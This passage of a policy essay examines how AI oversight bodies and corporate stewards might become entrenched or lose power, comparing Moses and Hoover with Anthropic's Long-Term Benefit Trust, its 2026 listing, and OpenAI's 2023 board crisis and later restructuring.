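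Wray left the day before Trump's second inauguration, with about two and a half years left in his term, after Trump announced that he wanted someone else. The term limit has prevented another 48-year tenure without guaranteeing that directors serve the full ten years.

Mueller is the only director to have passed the limit. Barack Obama asked Congress to let Mueller stay for two more years, and both houses passed a law that applied only to him. The Senate then confirmed him 100–0. Congress can evidently waive a ban on reappointment for an official it likes, but it has to do so openly, whereas Johnson's waiver for Hoover did not need a vote. Mueller's extension also had an end date.

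### Which powers an AI body might acquire

Moses and Hoover had four main sources of security between them, and an AI governance body could acquire a version of each.

| Source of entrenchment | Moses or Hoover | Possible AI equivalent | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tenure | Moses's fixed, renewable terms | Renewable terms for a director or board member | One term, with no reappointment |
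| Independent money | Triborough's tolls | Testing fees or a levy on developers | Outside audit and legislative control of spending |
| Contracts with third parties | Bond covenants | Long licenses or evaluation contracts | A sunset date that new commitments cannot postpone |
| Secret information | Hoover's files | Confidential knowledge of models and companies | Outside audit with full access, plus term limits |

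Moses held twelve posts at once, so a term limit on one would not have been enough. The charter of an AI body should also bar its leaders from holding other powerful offices at the same time. Limits on individuals accomplish less where members choose their own successors, as some company trustees do. A ten-year term may be too long for AI, since the director could control testing through many generations of models. A shorter single term would give the director less time to build a personal following, but the body would lose experienced people sooner.

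Fee income is the easiest of the four to control. A levy on developers to pay for independent testing, like the central fund in Gujarat, could produce a large, steady income that would protect testers from budget cuts. Congress could keep most of that protection by setting the levy for several years at a time, while banning the body from borrowing against future income and requiring it to return any large surplus. An outside auditor should check where the money goes, since Moses used contracts to win allies.

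Long contracts, which Wilf-Townsend favored for private evaluators, are harder to judge. An evaluator with a twenty-year contract could become as hard to replace as Triborough's board, and developers with long licenses might defend the regulator that issued them. The Contract Clause restricts only states, so programs like Connecticut's run the greatest risk of being unable to change the terms. Congress has more freedom, although the government could still owe damages for breaking a contract. State and federal legislators could both specify in the license or contract that later laws may change it.

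Legislators could also set a fixed expiration date for the whole arrangement in the statute. This would work better than Triborough's rule because neither the officials nor their creditors could move the date, though opponents of AI regulation could still let the body expire.

Confidential knowledge is probably the most serious danger, because an AI tester needs it to do the job. The director might know how to defeat a model's safeguards, which company had concealed an accident, or which flaws had not been fixed. A company that feared disclosure would hesitate to complain about the director, and the White House might keep a bad director because the private reports were useful. Publishing everything would remove the director's advantage but could also help attackers.

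The classified testing process that Trump ordered in June 2026 makes outside checks harder, because an auditor without clearance could not see the evidence. The law could give cleared auditors full access and require the body to log every search of its confidential records. It could also require the body to send copies of important findings to a second institution, such as a congressional committee, so that a director could not decide alone who learned of them. Auditors should have a separate budget and appointing authority, because a director who could choose them or cut their funding could avoid the audit.

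## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's board: stewards inside companies

The ruling in *Slaughter* does not bind private companies. An AI company can write almost any removal rule into its charter, including one that stops investors from dismissing the people who oversee it. Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose most of its directors, and OpenAI put a nonprofit board above its business.

Both businesses are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose stated in the charter. This legal form doesn't protect the directors, because stockholders normally elect them as in any other company, so Anthropic and OpenAI had to add special voting rights.

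### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and gave it Class T stock, which pays nothing. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on November 17. This power grew in stages as Anthropic reached time and funding milestones.

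Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic first published its prospectus in October. Lichtenberg (2026) listed the four trustees in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June, once chaired the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them is mainly an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. Two of the original trustees specialized in AI safety, and both had left by 2024.

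Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic says they choose successors "in consultation with" the company and have no financial stake in it. A one-year term gives each trustee very little security, since the others can decline to re-elect a dissenter without stating a cause. But the trustees are much safer as a group, because Anthropic's managers cannot vote them out.

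It was harder to tell whether anyone could dismiss a trustee mid-year. In early October Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and loops urged it to do so. Two weeks later, days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also complained that the rules were undisclosed.

Trustees who own no stock can still have reasons to please the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, served as a trustee and then became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). Stubbs joined the trust only weeks after leaving an advisory role in which he had helped Harvard obtain access to Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *Former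 Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*). Neither man's history suggests misconduct. But a trustee who hopes for an executive job has much the same incentive as a regulator who hopes for reappointment, and Anthropic could reduce it by barring trustees from company jobs for a few years after they leave the trust.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They advise the company's leaders and receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz reported that the trust can block important decisions, though on loops's reading of the charter, it would have to do so through the directors it elects.

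The trust therefore has little power if it leaves its board seats empty. Before the stock market listing, it filled four of the seven seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For at least four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, even though the trustees could have restored their majority with one appointment.

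### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This override was meant as a safeguard in case the experimental structure went wrong. Loops could not find it in the charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter did allow the trust's stock to become ordinary shares, but only if the trust agreed. Amazon and Google could not contribute to a supermajority because their shares carried no votes.

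The listing closed on November 20, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total. The trust kept its majority of the board, and its share has no expiration date. But Anthropic also issued one new Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sells later. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes.

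| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the board | The trust, with four of seven seats | The trust |
| Other directors | Common stockholders chose two and preferred stockholders one | The co-founders' share normally decides |
| Overruling the trust | A stockholder supermajority | The co-founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The last row matters most for the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic created another class of stock, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders, and it carries votes only on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right, the listing largely shifted the power to override the trust from outside investors to the people the trust is supposed to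 watch.

Public stockholders share the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote, and the company told them that they will usually be unable to affect the outcome. Their votes matter only if a majority of the continuing co-founders cannot agree, because the founders' share then follows the public vote.

The founders' share of control also ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The staggered terms would force a hostile buyer to win two annual elections before it controlled the board. But a buyer could not gain control this way while the trust still elects a majority, so the staggered terms are mainly a precaution in case the trust loses its share too.

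Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's independence rules. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. The trust can still elect anyone to its own seats, but an executive now helps vet the people who will supervise her.

The listing strengthened one form of accountability. Delaware law lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue the directors for failing to balance its interests, but in a private company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares. At the $965 billion valuation of May 2026, that stake would have been worth about $19 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, which was roughly 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects directors who make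 an informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. People who own no stock cannot sue on this ground, even if the company's conduct harms them.

### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return, and it left the nonprofit's board in charge of both. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

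On paper, OpenAI's directors were more secure than almost any official discussed so far. The nonprofit had no stockholders, and the directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. OpenAI had told investors that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity and that they should regard their money as something like a donation. Only a court could have removed directors against the board's wishes, most likely at the request of an attorney general.

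On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day. After a weekend of failed negotiations, the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

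More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman reached an agreement to return late on Tuesday, four days after the board fired him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

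The employees could make this threat at little risk to themselves because Microsoft had the computing power they needed, broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, and enough money to match their pay. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some investors considered suing the directors, but their contracts gave them little to sue over, and they had much more leverage by withholding money.

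This did not change the directors' legal authority, but it threatened to leave them in charge of a company with hardly any staff. The New York Times reported that Toner told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the legal duty, but refusing to give in would probably not have stopped the work, because most of the researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, outside the control of any nonprofit board.

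Because no one could force the directors out, they could bargain over their replacements. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and the parties agreed to an outside investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale finished in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary. According to that summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, the board had acted within its discretion, and Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

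The directors could dismiss Altman without cause, but they needed employees to believe they had one. Toner said months later that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly withheld information. If the board had given specific examples on the first day, it might have won over some of the staff, though probably not many while the share sale was at risk. The notice and hearing that Lisa Cook won at the Federal Reserve protect the accused official. In a company, they could also protect those who dismiss an executive, because a documented hearing would give them a case to show the staff.

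### The 2025 restructuring and the attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities, partly because the people a charity is supposed to benefit usually cannot sue it. Delaware's attorney general had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's did because it operated and held assets there. The two attorneys general had more influence over the company's structure than the board of 2023 did.

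In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. After discussions with Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings and Bonta let a revised plan go ahead on October 28, 2025, subject to written commitments.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 percent. Special voting rights let the foundation appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

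The commitments also changed what those directors may consider. On most questions they weigh profits against the public purpose, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. On safety and security, Jennings's conditions require them to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also tell her office in advance about significant changes to its governance.

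A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to reduce a risk and can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time. The committee's power is close to what the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary, except that the President cannot dismiss the committee's members.

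The committee's independence from the company is less impressive. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so the other three members of his committee were overseeing a company they also helped direct. Jennings gave OpenAI one year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. That requirement is modest, because two directors cannot outvote the rest.

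These commitments were still in force in June 2026, when OpenAI was expected to seek its own stock market listing. A scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The agreement's weak point is that the officials who imposed the conditions can also relax them, and OpenAI would probably ask them to when a great deal of money depended on the answer.

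### Do the stewards answer to anyone?

Critics object that these arrangements may let a handful of people chosen by one another make decisions that affect everyone. Popular AI argued that Anthropic's structure concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments about safety and access could shape Claude for years. With a government regulator, voters can at least replace the president or the legislature. Nobody outside the trust elects its trustees, and nobody outside OpenAI's board elected the directors who dismissed Altman.

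One reply is that if Anthropic abolished its trust, the power to elect most of its directors would pass to stockholders, and in practice to the co-founders, whom the public did not choose either. Trustees who own no stock are arguably better placed than investors to consider the public. This is a good defense of having a trust, but it does not justify keeping the trust's rules secret, as Anthropic did for more than three years.

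The attorneys general provide a stronger answer for OpenAI. Voters in both states elect them, and neither can remove a Foundation director without persuading a judge that the director violated a legal duty. In effect, the directors have for-cause protection, because an independent court decides whether there is cause. An administration angry about a safety decision could not use this route by itself, because the attorneys general do not work for the President.

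An attorney general has many other charities to watch and few staff who can judge whether a frontier model is safe. States also have interests other than safety. Bonta's agreement included a commitment that OpenAI would remain in California, which could make his office reluctant to push the company too hard. Anthropic was never a charity, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect when it went public. Its stockholders can sue the directors, but most stockholders bought shares to make money and would be unlikely to complain that the company had been too careless with the public.

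### Do they give way when money is at stake?

The events of November 2023 are the best evidence for the other main criticism, that stewards stand firm only until the consequences become serious. OpenAI's directors had all the formal power they needed, but they lost to people who had no formal power. The December 2024 plan also supports this criticism, because a later board was ready to give up the nonprofit's control to raise capital, and state officials did more than the directors to stop it.

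OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that the directors were replaced because they handled one dismissal badly, not because investors can always win, and that the nonprofit kept control in 2025 even though some investors would have preferred otherwise. But the nonprofit's continued control depended on the attorneys general, so it is better evidence of the value of outside supervision than of the board's strength.

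Anthropic's listing is the more encouraging case. Investors paid about $94 billion for shares that gave them almost no influence over the company, and the trust kept its majority. This is some evidence that a company can raise money without giving up its stewards. But Anthropic was in unusual demand, and a weaker company might not get the same terms. The paper on OpenAI's structure that Fortune described also preferred Anthropic's model, but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The listing reduced the danger from outside investors but not the danger from inside the company.

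The co-founders and employees, who according to Mowshowitz can together overrule the trust, have a financial stake in its decisions. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, which were worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, but each would still keep about $4 billion at that price. Employees own stock too. If the trust's directors delayed an important model for a year, the people with the most to lose could override the delay.

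They might not use it. Many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and the founders voluntarily gave up control of the board when they created the trust. Nobody can tell yet whether they would, because the trustees have not had a public fight with the company over safety. OpenAI's employees also worked for an organization with a mission to benefit humanity, and almost all of them sided with the chief executive within three days.

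A charter can help with this by requiring directors to give staff written reasons when they dismiss a chief executive, and to name in advance a successor who has agreed to serve. Contracts with suppliers of computing power could bar those suppliers from recruiting the company's researchers for several months after such a dismissal, although some courts would refuse to enforce such a ban. The stewards could also hold a reserve large enough to buy employees' shares at the last agreed price if a sale collapses. That would have cost far more than OpenAI's nonprofit had in 2023, but the Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion two years later.
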